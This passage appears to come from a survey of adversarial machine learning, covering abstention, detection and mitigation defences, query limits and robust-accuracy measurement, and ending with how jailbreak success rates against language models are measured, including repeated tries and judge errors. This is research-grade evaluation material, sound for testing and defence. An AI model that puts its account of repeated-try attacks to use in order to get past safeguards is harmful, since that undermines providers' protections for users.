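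The case of an interval with no positive training examples shows how the loss assigned to abstaining affects the decision. Suppose each error adds 1 to the loss and each abstention adds α = 0.1. If 100 test inputs fall into the same gap, labelling them all negative risks a loss of 100, while abstaining on all of them gives a loss of 10, so the method abstains. If they fall into 100 different gaps, the true interval can contain only one of them. Labelling them all negative then risks a loss of 1, while abstaining would still give 10, so the method labels them.

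With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

α · (share of test inputs replaced) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the second term is 0.64%. If the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs and α = 0.1, the average cost is at most 3.64%. A defender who knew which inputs were replaced and abstained on exactly those would still have an average cost of 3%. Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) limit of the earlier model because they bound one combined cost instead of keeping both rates low. An average cost of 3.64% could still mean 364 errors in a batch of 10,000, so this method doesn't guarantee that the attacker never succeeds either.

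For classification, min-max abstention needs the same subroutine as Rejectron to find the best classifier. Kalai and Kanade point out that this is NP-hard even for some simple classes, such as rules of the form "positive if the message contains this word or that word". They give a complete, efficient algorithm for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. This algorithm doesn't need an unrealistic subroutine, but linear regression is a much simpler kind of prediction than recognising photographs or spam.

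### When the attacker and defender have limited computing power

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, put limits on the computation that both sides can do. The game has three rounds:

1. The defender trains a model f and publishes it.
2. The attacker studies f and sends a batch of inputs, which may be anything.
3. The defender answers each input and may flag it as suspicious.

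The defender succeeds if most of its answers are correct, or if it flags the attacker's inputs noticeably more often than ordinary ones. The attacker must therefore send inputs that cause many errors but look ordinary to the defender. Unlike Rejectron, a defence in this setting may have to commit to a flagging rule before it sees any of the attacker's inputs.

In the third round, a defender using detection answers with the published model f and flags inputs using a rule chosen during training. A defender using mitigation does more work after the inputs arrive and can give answers that f would not have given. Gluch and colleagues call detection an "adversarial defence" and mitigation an "active adversarial defence".

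Any defence by detection is also a defence by mitigation in which the defender repeats f's answers. For classification, the defender can turn any defence by mitigation into a defence by detection. To do so, the defender tosses a private coin during training. On heads, the detection rule flags whatever the mitigation defence would flag. On tails, it computes the label the mitigation defence would give and flags the input if f's label is different.

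Suppose f gets 80% of the attacker's inputs wrong and the mitigation defence gets only 5% wrong, so their labels differ on at least 75% of those inputs. If each gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, their labels differ on at most 2% of them, and the difference in flags exposes the attack. The coin is necessary because the mitigation defence may keep its error rate low by flagging inputs instead of answering them correctly. The new defence needs about as much computation as the old one's two phases together, and it detects attacks less sharply because it makes each check only half the time.

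This argument works because a classification question has only one correct answer, so if two labels differ, at least one is wrong. In a generative task, an input may have many correct answers. Two programs asked for a sentence about watches will probably write different ones, which doesn't show that either has failed.

### A task on which mitigation does better

Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task in which every detection defence within a certain resource limit fails, but a mitigation defence succeeds. The task uses a long computation that many parallel processors cannot speed up much. Each question contains the state of this computation after some number of steps, ℓ, and a short proof that the state is genuine. A correct answer is a state at least √ℓ steps later, with its own proof.

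Ordinary questions come from very early in the computation. Half are encrypted in a way that lets a program compute on them without decrypting them, so the defender can't see how many steps they represent.

Suppose the defender can afford a million steps during training. The attack on the published model f works as follows:

1. The attacker gives f an early question, and uses its answer as the next question.
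2. Each correct answer is itself a later state, so after roughly 2,000 rounds the questions have moved about a million steps along the computation.
3. The training program never got much further than that, and f is too cheap to run to do the missing steps itself. At some point it gives a wrong answer.
4. The attacker encrypts the question that f got wrong and sends it to the defender, who can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question.

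An attacker needs keys for some of the encrypted questions to check f's encrypted answers, and the construction provides them. Providing these keys also prevents the defender from hiding a stronger model that works only on encrypted questions.

A defence by mitigation takes the state in the attacker's question and continues the computation for about 1,000 more steps. That is enough for a correct answer, because the attacker also has a limited budget and can't have produced a state much beyond the millionth step. A defender who wanted only to detect the attack could do the same extra work, but could not use the result to judge f's answer, because the two might differ even if both were correct.

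In another version of the task, the defender needs fresh data instead of extra computation. The questions contain proofs that somebody has collected a certain number of digital signatures, and the defender can answer the attacker only by collecting more signatures after the question arrives.

Under several cryptographic assumptions, these tasks show that work done after seeing the input can give protection that no fixed model that uses little compute can match. Nobody needs to solve such tasks in practice, and evidence from real systems is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite tests by Croce and colleagues in 2022, in which defences that adapt to each input were slower than fixed ones and did no better against attackers who took the defence into account. They also cite work by Zaremba and colleagues in 2025, which found that letting language models reason for longer made them more robust against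 many attacks, with exceptions such as when an attacker could make the model reason less. Longer reasoning is quite different from the defences in the theorem, which do a separate computation whose result comes with a proof.

### Attacks that no limited defender can resist

For some classification tasks, neither detection nor mitigation helps. Gluch and colleagues give an example based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. An ordinary input consists of the public key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The true label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can learn to label these inputs perfectly by reading the unencrypted bit.

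An attacker chooses the encrypted and unencrypted bits independently at random, so the unencrypted bit gives the wrong label half the time. Without the secret key, the defender can neither find the true label nor tell that the input is unusual. The same attack works against every defender with limited computing power, which makes it a *transferable attack*. A defender could avoid errors by always abstaining, but would then abstain on ordinary inputs too.

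This is consistent with the guarantee for Rejectron. If C contains one decryption rule for each possible secret key, a subroutine that finds a rule fitting enough training examples would in effect break the encryption. Rejectron's guarantee assumes that such a subroutine exists, while Gluch and colleagues rule it out by limiting the defender's computing power.

Every learnable classification task provably has either a defence or a transferable attack when one side has at least roughly the square of the other side's resources. The proof doesn't show which of the two applies to a particular spam filter or image classifier.

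### Models that change after deployment

Goodfellow reached a related conclusion in 2019 from the repeated test set attack. He argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point. Adversarial training and certificates don't stop the attacker from exploiting the same weak point again if the model never changes.

Adding randomness doesn't remove the problem if the probabilities stay the same from one query to the next. If a model picks its label at random each time, and gives some wrong label to an input more often than the correct one, the correct label has a probability of at most ½, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. An attacker who keeps submitting that input will therefore make the model wrong at least half the time in the long run.

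The attacker has to work harder to find such an input, because a single mistake may have happened by chance. He can submit several candidates 20 times each, keep the one with the most errors, and continue looking if he thinks a better one exists. The lower limit of one half applies only if the model always gives a label. A model that abstains on the input 40% of the time, gives a wrong label 35% of the time and gives the correct one 25% of the time is wrong less than half the time, but an attacker can still exploit it indefinitely. An attacker who needs a specific wrong label also has a weaker guarantee, because even if that label is the most likely of k, its probability could be only slightly above 1/k.

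Barreno and colleagues proposed randomly changing the decision boundary to defend against an attacker who must use one particular input. This may be less useful against an attacker who can search for an input that the classifier gets wrong most of the time, despite the random changes.

Goodfellow's simplest example of a changing model remembers every input and abstains if it sees the same one again. With a natural error rate of 2%, an attacker who submits 10,000 different ordinary inputs causes about 200 errors on average. Against a fixed model, the attacker could keep resubmitting the first misclassified input and cause about 9,950 errors in the same number of attempts. If the attacker needs a specific wrong label, the changing model can answer repeated inputs with a random label instead of abstaining. With k possible labels, the attacker then gets the needed one only one time in k.

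Goodfellow presents this defence as a demonstration and describes several ways in which it would fail:

- Changing one pixel makes a repeated input look new. The defender can reject near-copies too, but then needs a reliable measure of similarity, and attackers have repeatedly defeated the perceptual hashes that websites use for this purpose.
- An attacker with his own copy of the model can collect different mistakes in advance and submit each one once. At an error rate of 2%, he would need about 500,000 ordinary inputs to find 10,000 mistakes, and all 10,000 of his submissions would then succeed.
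- Legitimate inputs also repeat. If a shop sends the same newsletter to a million customers, the filter would abstain on every copy after the first.

An attacker could exploit the newsletter problem to block a bank's standard message by submitting a copy first, so that the filter abstains when the bank sends it. A fixed filter would have resisted this attack on availability.

A better defence would change its decisions in ways the attacker can't predict, so that even a complete copy of the model soon goes out of date. Goodfellow hopes for this but doesn't have a method. The decision boundary can't move far from the correct one without causing mistakes on ordinary inputs, which limits how unpredictable the model can be. He suggests abstaining on inputs close to the boundary. That wouldn't help with mistakes far from the boundary, where the model is confidently wrong and small shifts in the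 boundary don't change the label.

Frequent updates also carry risks. Goodfellow acknowledges that training can ruin a model, and that nobody can yet verify in advance that a training program will keep producing good updates. An attacker might also influence the updates, as in the "spam foretold" attack, which uses harmless mail to prepare a filter to accept a later advertisement. A certified radius applies to one version of a classifier, so the defender would have to recompute it after each change.

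Goodfellow's argument shows that an attacker can repeat any mistake a fixed model makes, but changing the model may not be enough to defend it. He expects a successful defence to need several parts that work together, and warns that adding just one of them may bring no measurable benefit. *Beyond Perturbations* describes one way to combine changing behaviour with abstention, by making decisions that depend on the whole batch of submitted inputs. In the letters experiment, this caught near-copies that a memory that only recognises exact copies would have missed.

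A familiar defence is to retrain a model on attacks that have already happened. Gilmer and colleagues, following Biggio, Fumera and Roli, call such defences *reactive* and distinguish them from *proactive* defences, which have to anticipate the attack. A reactive defence gives little protection against the first use of a new method, or against an attacker who searches for a new attack after every update.

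### Limits on tries and accounts

Some measures make mistakes harder to find or exploit without changing the classifier. One is to limit the number of queries. This hinders attackers more than most legitimate users, who need few queries, because a test set attack needs 1/r queries on average, where r is the classifier's error rate. If r = 0.1%, an attacker limited to ten queries has about a 1% chance of finding a mistake.

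This protection disappears if he can open 100 accounts, because 1,000 tries give him a 63% chance. A limit per account is only as strong as the checks on new accounts. It would do little against the person uploading fake images anonymously, but could stop an attacker whose account depends on a verified bank card. Limits also hinder an attacker with one required input if he has to find the boundary by sending queries, as in the searches of the two Hotmail filters.

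Query limits and model updates can support each other. Goodfellow suggests restricting queries so that attackers can't find weaknesses faster than updates remove them. If r = 0.1% and an attacker can make ten tries a day, he has about a 7% chance of finding a mistake in a week's 70 tries. If a weekly update then changes the model's mistakes, he has to start again.

Banning an account after a failed attempt forces the attacker to use another account for each new candidate. A spammer with thousands of stolen accounts may accept losing some, but a person who wants to post from one established account can't. Neither limits nor bans hinder an attacker who can search on his own copy of the model, so they work best if the owner keeps the model private.

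### Other sensors and human review

A second source of information can catch inputs that fool the classifier. A car that checks its camera against a map of known stop signs can still stop at a junction where a vandal has covered the sign with stickers. This helps most if the attacker needs to cause a crash at that particular junction, because an attacker who doesn't care where the crash happens could look for a new sign that isn't on the map.

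Adding a depth sensor to a phone's face recognition would stop a thief who holds up a flat picture, though a good mask might still work. If the camera and the sensor each accept 1% of fakes and their errors are independent, only one fake in 10,000 gets past both. A thief with 100 fakes to choose from has a 1% chance that at least one works, compared with 63% with the camera alone. The benefit is smaller if fakes that fool the camera are also more likely to fool the sensor.

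The only lasting way to detect fake images may be to add information to genuine ones. Goodfellow expects that, with enough data and computation, fakes would eventually match real images so closely that a detector could only guess. He suggests that cryptographic signatures on genuine images could be more useful than detectors. An attacker would then need a valid signature, which choosing a different fake wouldn't provide.

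Human review works well with abstention because a person can examine the inputs that the classifier declines to label. It hinders an attacker whose inputs fool the classifier but look plainly wrong to people, such as a picture of noise that the classifier labels as a television. It helps less with content that people find hard to judge. Gilmer and colleagues point out that disguises can deceive people and that small changes to an image may mislead them when they have little time.

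Reviewers can also correct the classifier. Goodfellow recommends *active learning*, in which the system sends inputs that look like part of an attack to reviewers, who supply the true labels. If a thousand near-copies of one picture arrive, a reviewer may need to label only one before the defender can block the rest.

When people review the inputs a classifier abstains on, an attacker can overwhelm them by sending many different inputs. Reviewers who can check 1,000 pictures a day would fall behind if the classifier abstained on 10,000, and legitimate users would wait in the same queue. A system that relies on review therefore also needs to limit submissions, especially if the attacker gains from delaying everyone else.

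## Which robustness measurements fit which attacker

To find out whether a defence works, a defender has to measure it against the attacker she expects. Most papers on small changes to inputs report robust accuracy, which measures robustness against some attackers much better than others.

### Robust accuracy as an average of worst cases

If N(x₀) is again the set of inputs within the perturbation budget of x₀, then

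robust accuracy = average over (x₀, y) of [ min over x in N(x₀) of 1{f(x) = y} ]

where x₀ is a test input and y is its label. The expression 1{f(x) = y} equals 1 if the classifier's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is 1 only if every allowed version of x₀ gets the correct label, so a single harmful change makes the whole test input count as a failure. The average is the share of test inputs that have no harmful change.

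Goodfellow calls benchmarks of this kind "expectimax" because they take an expected value over starting inputs and a maximum over changes to them. He points out that they are not truly worst-case, since the attacker doesn't choose the starting input.

Suppose a test set has ten photographs with 1,000 allowed versions each, and four of the photographs have one harmful version each. The classifier is right on 99.96% of all versions, but its robust accuracy is 60%. If every version of those four photographs were harmful, robust accuracy would still be 60%. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier may not care about the difference, because he can compute which version to send. An attacker who has to guess would need about 500 tries on average to find the one harmful version for one of those photographs, but only one try if all its versions are harmful.

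Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, criticise the measure for hiding this difference. They are mainly concerned with systems that nobody is attacking, such as a medical classifier whose images contain random noise from the scanner. A network that withstands every change to 80% of the images, but often fails on the rest, may misdiagnose more patients than one that withstands 95% of random changes across all images. The average over random changes is therefore the better measurement for such a classifier.

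A robust accuracy of 60% is only a starting estimate for somebody concerned with one required input, because it is measured across all test inputs and may differ between kinds of input. Suppose a test set has 1,000 road photographs, 50 of them showing stop signs. A classifier could be robust on 590 of the other 950 photographs and on only 10 of the stop signs, which would make its robust accuracy 60% overall and 20% for stop signs. A defender who knows which sign matters should test or certify photographs of that sign.

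If 60% of starting inputs are safe, an attacker who chooses the input can look for one of the other 40%. If he tries ten independent candidates, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is breakable.

Published figures can also be too high, because the experimenters' attacks may miss harmful changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together found 18 proposed defences weaker than their designers had reported. They recommend checking for "hardness inversion", where a defence scores better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. A more powerful attacker can do everything the weaker one can, so such a result means the experimenters haven't found the best attack.

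Measured robustness depends on the choice of attack, even for established defences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracy for eleven ImageNet classifiers under a single strong attack and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack.

### Two models whose ranking reverses

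Suppose model A has a natural error rate of 2% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while model B has a natural error rate of 10% and a robust accuracy of 60%. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs unchanged needs 1/r tries on average, where r is the natural error rate, so he needs 50 tries against model A and 10 against model B. An attacker who can also alter inputs submits each one with the most harmful allowed change and moves on to another if it fails. His chance of success per input is 1 minus the robust accuracy, which is 100% against model A and 40% against model B.

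| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 60% |
| Average tries with unaltered inputs | 50 | 10 |
| Average tries with altered inputs | 1 | 2.5 |

Model A withstands the first attacker five times as long as model B does, but model B withstands the second attacker two and a half times as long as model A does, so neither model is more secure in general.

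Unlike the two attackers above, an attacker who must use one particular input can't switch to another after a failure, so the averages in the table don't apply to him. If he may alter the input, he is certain to succeed against model A. Against model B, he has a 40% chance of success if his input is typical of the test set, but further tries won't help if it is one of the safe inputs.

The figure of 2.5 is the number of starting inputs the attacker examines. With a private copy of model B, the attacker could examine them in advance, so the system's owner would see only one attempt.

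### Published accuracies

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench entries with the best undefended networks. The table combines the paper's figures with figures from April 2026 copies of the RobustBench leaderboards. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

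| Photographs | Budget | Undefended, natural accuracy | Defended, natural accuracy | Defended, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The defended networks date from 2023 and 2024, and Bunzel found no newer entries. Model B is close to the average for 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, which is 87.49% natural accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

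The ImageNet figure for robust accuracy may be too high. That network uses MeanSparse, an add-on applied after training. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same add-on scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10% because another attack succeeded more often. On CIFAR-100, the figure for a MeanSparse network fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

An attacker who submits unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs needs 200 tries on average to cause an error in the best undefended network and about 16 in the defended one. An attacker who can alter the photographs needs about 3.8 tries against the defended network and probably one or two against the undefended one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all networks without special training to below 10%. The ranking of these real networks therefore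 reverses when the attacker can alter the inputs, as it did for models A and B.

The defence explains only part of the gap in natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the defended networks were on average 12.0 points below the best undefended network, but only 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The best undefended networks often have newer designs.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) provides a closer match to models A and B. It trained networks of one design with several fast versions of adversarial training. In one version the training failed, and the network had 84.89% natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Another version produced a network with 79.81% natural accuracy and 42.43% robust accuracy. A designer who looked only at natural accuracy would have picked the first network.

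### Which label an attack has to contradict

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer with the label of the starting input, although the attacker submits something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. With x₀ as the starting input, x as the submitted input and y( ) as the true label, they are:

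| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Label that the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x) ≠ f(x₀) | None |
| Corrupted instance | f(x) ≠ y(x₀) | That of the starting input |
| Error region | f(x) ≠ y(x) | That of the submitted input |

All three give the same result if the classifier labels x₀ correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. Otherwise their results can be very different. Diochnos and colleagues show this with rules that classify an input as positive only if certain yes-or-no features are all present.

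For example, suppose each input has ten features. The true rule requires the first two, but the classifier has learned to require all ten. Starting inputs are random, with each feature present half of the time, and the attacker may switch features on or off. The average number of switches he needs is:

- 5.0 under prediction change
- 4.0 under corrupted instance
- 1.0 under error region

The classifier is wrong whenever the first two features are present and any other is missing. An attacker can therefore usually cause a real error by switching on only whichever of the first two are missing, which is one feature on average. To change the prediction from negative to positive, he has to switch on every missing feature. But the true rule also labels an input with all ten features positive, so the classifier is then correct. Measuring robustness by prediction change makes this classifier look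 five times as robust as it is.

The same definition can also make a good classifier look fragile. If the classifier had learned the true rule exactly, an attacker could still change its prediction with 1.25 switches on average, and each new prediction would be correct. Under the error region definition, no number of switches would succeed, because the classifier would make no errors. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error region definition whenever the attacker wants to cause a misclassification.

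It is also the hardest to use, because it requires knowing the true label of x. Wang and colleagues say it typically cannot be measured for that reason, and use the corrupted-instance measurement instead. Gilmer and colleagues describe the perturbation budget as a way of spreading labels. Once a person has labelled one photograph, experimenters can check any number of versions within the budget without more labelling. The inputs within the budget of labelled examples are only a small fraction of possible inputs, and it is difficult to evaluate a classifier automatically on the rest.

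Even inside the neighbourhoods, the original label is sometimes wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes the network with 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered photographs. People looked at those 2,629, and their answers suggested that 727 no longer showed a clear object of the original class. Excluding those 727 would raise the network's robust accuracy to about 79.5%. The study was small, but it suggests that more than a quarter of the recorded failures may not be real errors.

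*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) proposes defining attacks relative to a reference classifier, such as human vision. A change counts as an attack only if the reference gives the original and changed inputs the same label, and the model being tested agrees with that label on the original but not on the changed input. Inputs that the model already gets wrong count as natural errors.

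Suggala and colleagues use this definition to dispute the claim that high natural accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. The usual definition penalises a correct classifier for changing its answer between two nearby inputs, even when their labels differ. Suggala and colleagues prove that if the reference makes as few errors as possible, the classifier that minimises any weighted sum of natural and adversarial errors also makes the fewest natural errors. The theorem doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier, so it is compatible with the gaps that Bunzel measured.

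If an attacker builds an input from scratch, there is no starting input x₀, so only the error region definition applies of the three. Mistakes by the people who judge these inputs then matter much more than they do in an average error rate. If a classifier makes no errors but the judges wrongly overrule it on 1% of inputs, a benchmark would report a 1% error rate, which is only slightly too high. But an attacker who needs just one recorded failure would have a 95% chance of getting it by submitting 300 inputs.

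### The dispute over natural errors

Many defences increase a classifier's natural error rate, as in model B. Gilmer and colleagues disagree among themselves about how this affects security. In their main text, they argue that designers should assume that more natural errors make a system less secure. Such a defence makes the test set attack easier than it would be with no defence. They also argue that a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger part of the input space should, intuitively, be easier to attack.

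Goodfellow, one of the authors, replies in a subsection of his own that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter. For security, he asks whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether other models share them, which would let an attacker prepare on a different model. His example is a simple attack whose outputs have no volume, just as a line has no area. Most undefended networks still get those outputs wrong with very high probability, and the attack is so predictable that anyone can exploit it.

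Comparing models A and B supports the main text for some attackers and Goodfellow for others. An attacker who has five tries with unaltered inputs succeeds against model A about 10% of the time and against model B about 41% of the time, which is consistent with the main text. If the attacker has 10,000 tries and repeats the first success, the average error rate is 99.5% for model A and 99.9% for model B. Model A then gains almost no advantage from having a fifth as many natural errors, as Goodfellow argues. An attacker who can make small changes to inputs breaks model A immediately, so the main text's assumption ranks the two models incorrectly for that attacker.

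One could answer from the main text that model B's advantage depends on the attacker staying within the budget, and that the main text reports no real attacker who had to. Someone who covers a photograph with stickers might break both models on the first try, and model B would then have more natural errors without being any more robust against that attacker.

A low natural error rate is weak evidence of security against attackers who can search for errors, as in the experiment with concentric spheres. Conversely, adversarial training doubled the time people needed to fool the classifier that detects injuries in stories, without detectably changing its natural errors. Natural error is a good measure for attackers limited to ordinary inputs, but for other attackers, a defender has to measure how quickly they find a failure.

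Goodfellow suggests choosing between models according to how often the system will face an attacker. If a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker who makes small changes to random inputs, the overall error rates are

- model A: 0.02(1 − p) + 1.00p
- model B: 0.10(1 − p) + 0.40p

The two are equal at p ≈ 11.8%, so model B makes fewer errors overall only if the attacker supplies a larger share of the inputs than that. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph that makes the same comparison for three real models. In that graph, one defended model was preferable to the undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and the other defended model was never the best choice.

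This calculation suits a defender who cares about the total number of errors and can predict p. It is less useful against an attacker who controls how much he sends, because he can raise p whenever he likes.

### Measurements for different attackers

| The attacker | A suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| needs one input that the defender knows | Success on that input, under every change the attacker could really make |
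| needs one input that the defender can't predict | Robust accuracy over inputs of the same kind |
| can choose the input and needs one failure | Tries or hours until the first failure |
| gains from every failure | Error rate after the attacker has found a mistake and repeated it |
| faces a classifier that may abstain | Confident errors at a stated abstention rate |

Whether to count tries or hours depends on what limits the attacker. Tries matter most if each failure may lead to a ban or an arrest. If the attacker has a private copy of the model, he can make as many tries as he has time for, so hours matter most.

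A test in which nobody succeeds still gives information about how long a successful attack takes. Suppose ten people each attack a classifier for eight hours without success, for a total of 80 hours. If successes arrive at a constant average rate of one every μ hours, the chance of seeing none in 80 hours is e^(−80/μ), which is 5% when μ is about 27. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an average time of less than about 27 hours for people like these. It doesn't rule out that a more skilled attacker could succeed in an afternoon. The calculation also assumes a constant success rate, which won't hold if people learn from their failed attempts.

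For an attacker who repeats a mistake, the result depends on how soon the defender reacts. Suppose the defender notices each repeated mistake after 100 occurrences and corrects it without affecting any other input. The attacker needs 1/r tries to find a mistake and then sends 99 more copies before he has to start again. The long-run error rate is

100 / (1/r + 99)

which is about 67% for model A and 92% for model B. If nobody corrects mistakes, both rates approach 100%. Natural errors therefore matter more when the defender can respond, and a measurement of repeated attacks should include that response.

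The error rate of a classifier that can abstain is of little use without its abstention rate. Suppose one classifier gets 0.5% of ordinary inputs wrong and abstains on 5%, while another gets 0.2% wrong and abstains on 30%. If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the first classifier is better, with the equivalent of a 1.0% error rate compared with 3.2% for the second. If an abstention is a hundredth as bad, the second is slightly better, at 0.50% compared with 0.55%.

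These averages describe the service that ordinary users get. When the attacker can choose the input, the defender also has to measure how long it takes to find one confident error. Both results should be reported together, because a designer can usually improve one by making the other worse. Batch methods such as Rejectron allow a share of errors per batch, so a defender who uses one should also state the batch size.

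### One fixed request or any request

People who test the safety of language models often report an *attack success rate*. They take a list of requests that a model should refuse, attack the model with each one, and count how many it answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the figure is usually the share of the attacker's goals that succeed, not the share of attacks. Testers can raise it by trying each goal more times.

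Let pᵢ be the chance that one try at request i succeeds. The table compares two imaginary models on ten requests, with K = 50 independent tries. The first model has pᵢ = 20% for one request and 0% for the other nine. The second has pᵢ = 2% for all ten. Π denotes the product over all ten requests.

| Measurement | Formula | One weak request | Ten slightly weak requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success with one try | average of pᵢ | 2% | 2% |
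| Share of requests that succeed within K tries | average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K | 10% | 64% |
| Any success, one try per request | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | 20% | 18% |
| Any success, K tries per request | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)^K | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who needs one particular request answered has a better chance against the second model, because there is a nine in ten chance that the request he needs never succeeds against the first. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of the ten requests will almost certainly succeed against either model if he has 50 tries at each request. Both models have the same average success rate with one try, so that average can't show how they differ against the attacker with one particular request, or how badly both do against the attacker who would accept any of the ten.

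Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published research. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if at least one of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the older one got only one answer per request. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that the new attack is better.

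They also collected repeated answers to 100 requests from two versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, under 49 settings. Average success with one try stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied much more, and it was higher when the model's answers were more random, so an attacker who could keep trying would succeed on more requests under those settings. The average hardly changed because requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance, while many others became less likely to succeed.

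In a separate test, 83% of 160 requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. An earlier study reported 31% for single tries at the same requests, though the studies used different judges. The models tested are too old for these figures to describe current ones, but the arithmetic of repeated tries applies to any model.

Even the 83% is an average over fixed requests. An attacker who would accept any request on a list needs to succeed only once. Suppose average success with one try is 20% over 100 requests and the results are independent. If every request has the same success rate, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. If the rates differ, the chance is even lower.

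A list of requests also needs to contain things that an attacker would want and the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list may show only that the model answers acceptable questions.

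Errors by the judge, which is often another language model, can create differences between equally safe systems. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes that the judge recognises) · α + (share of failures that the judge counts as successes) · (1 − α)

Suppose the true attack success rate, α, is 50% for two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. Repeated tries make it more likely that the judge will record a false success. If it wrongly counts 1% of failures, it has a 39% chance of recording at least one success in 50 tries at a request that the model always refuses.

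A model's owner may also want to know how the worst request will behave after release, when there will be many more requests than in any test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) defines the risk of a request as the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n random requests has a higher risk is

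1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one request in a thousand has a risk above 1%, a particular user's request has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. A set of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a set of 5,000 has a chance of over 99%.

The study tested such forecasts on 7,725 requests, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. It used 30% of the requests to predict the risks of the rest. If paraphrases of the same original ended up in both groups, those risks were easier to predict than the risks of entirely new requests.

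Forecasts for much larger numbers of requests remain rough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. A method based on extreme value statistics had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two or more. A method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.37. For forecasts of 10,000 requests, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 reduced the extreme value method's error from 2.15 to 1.29.
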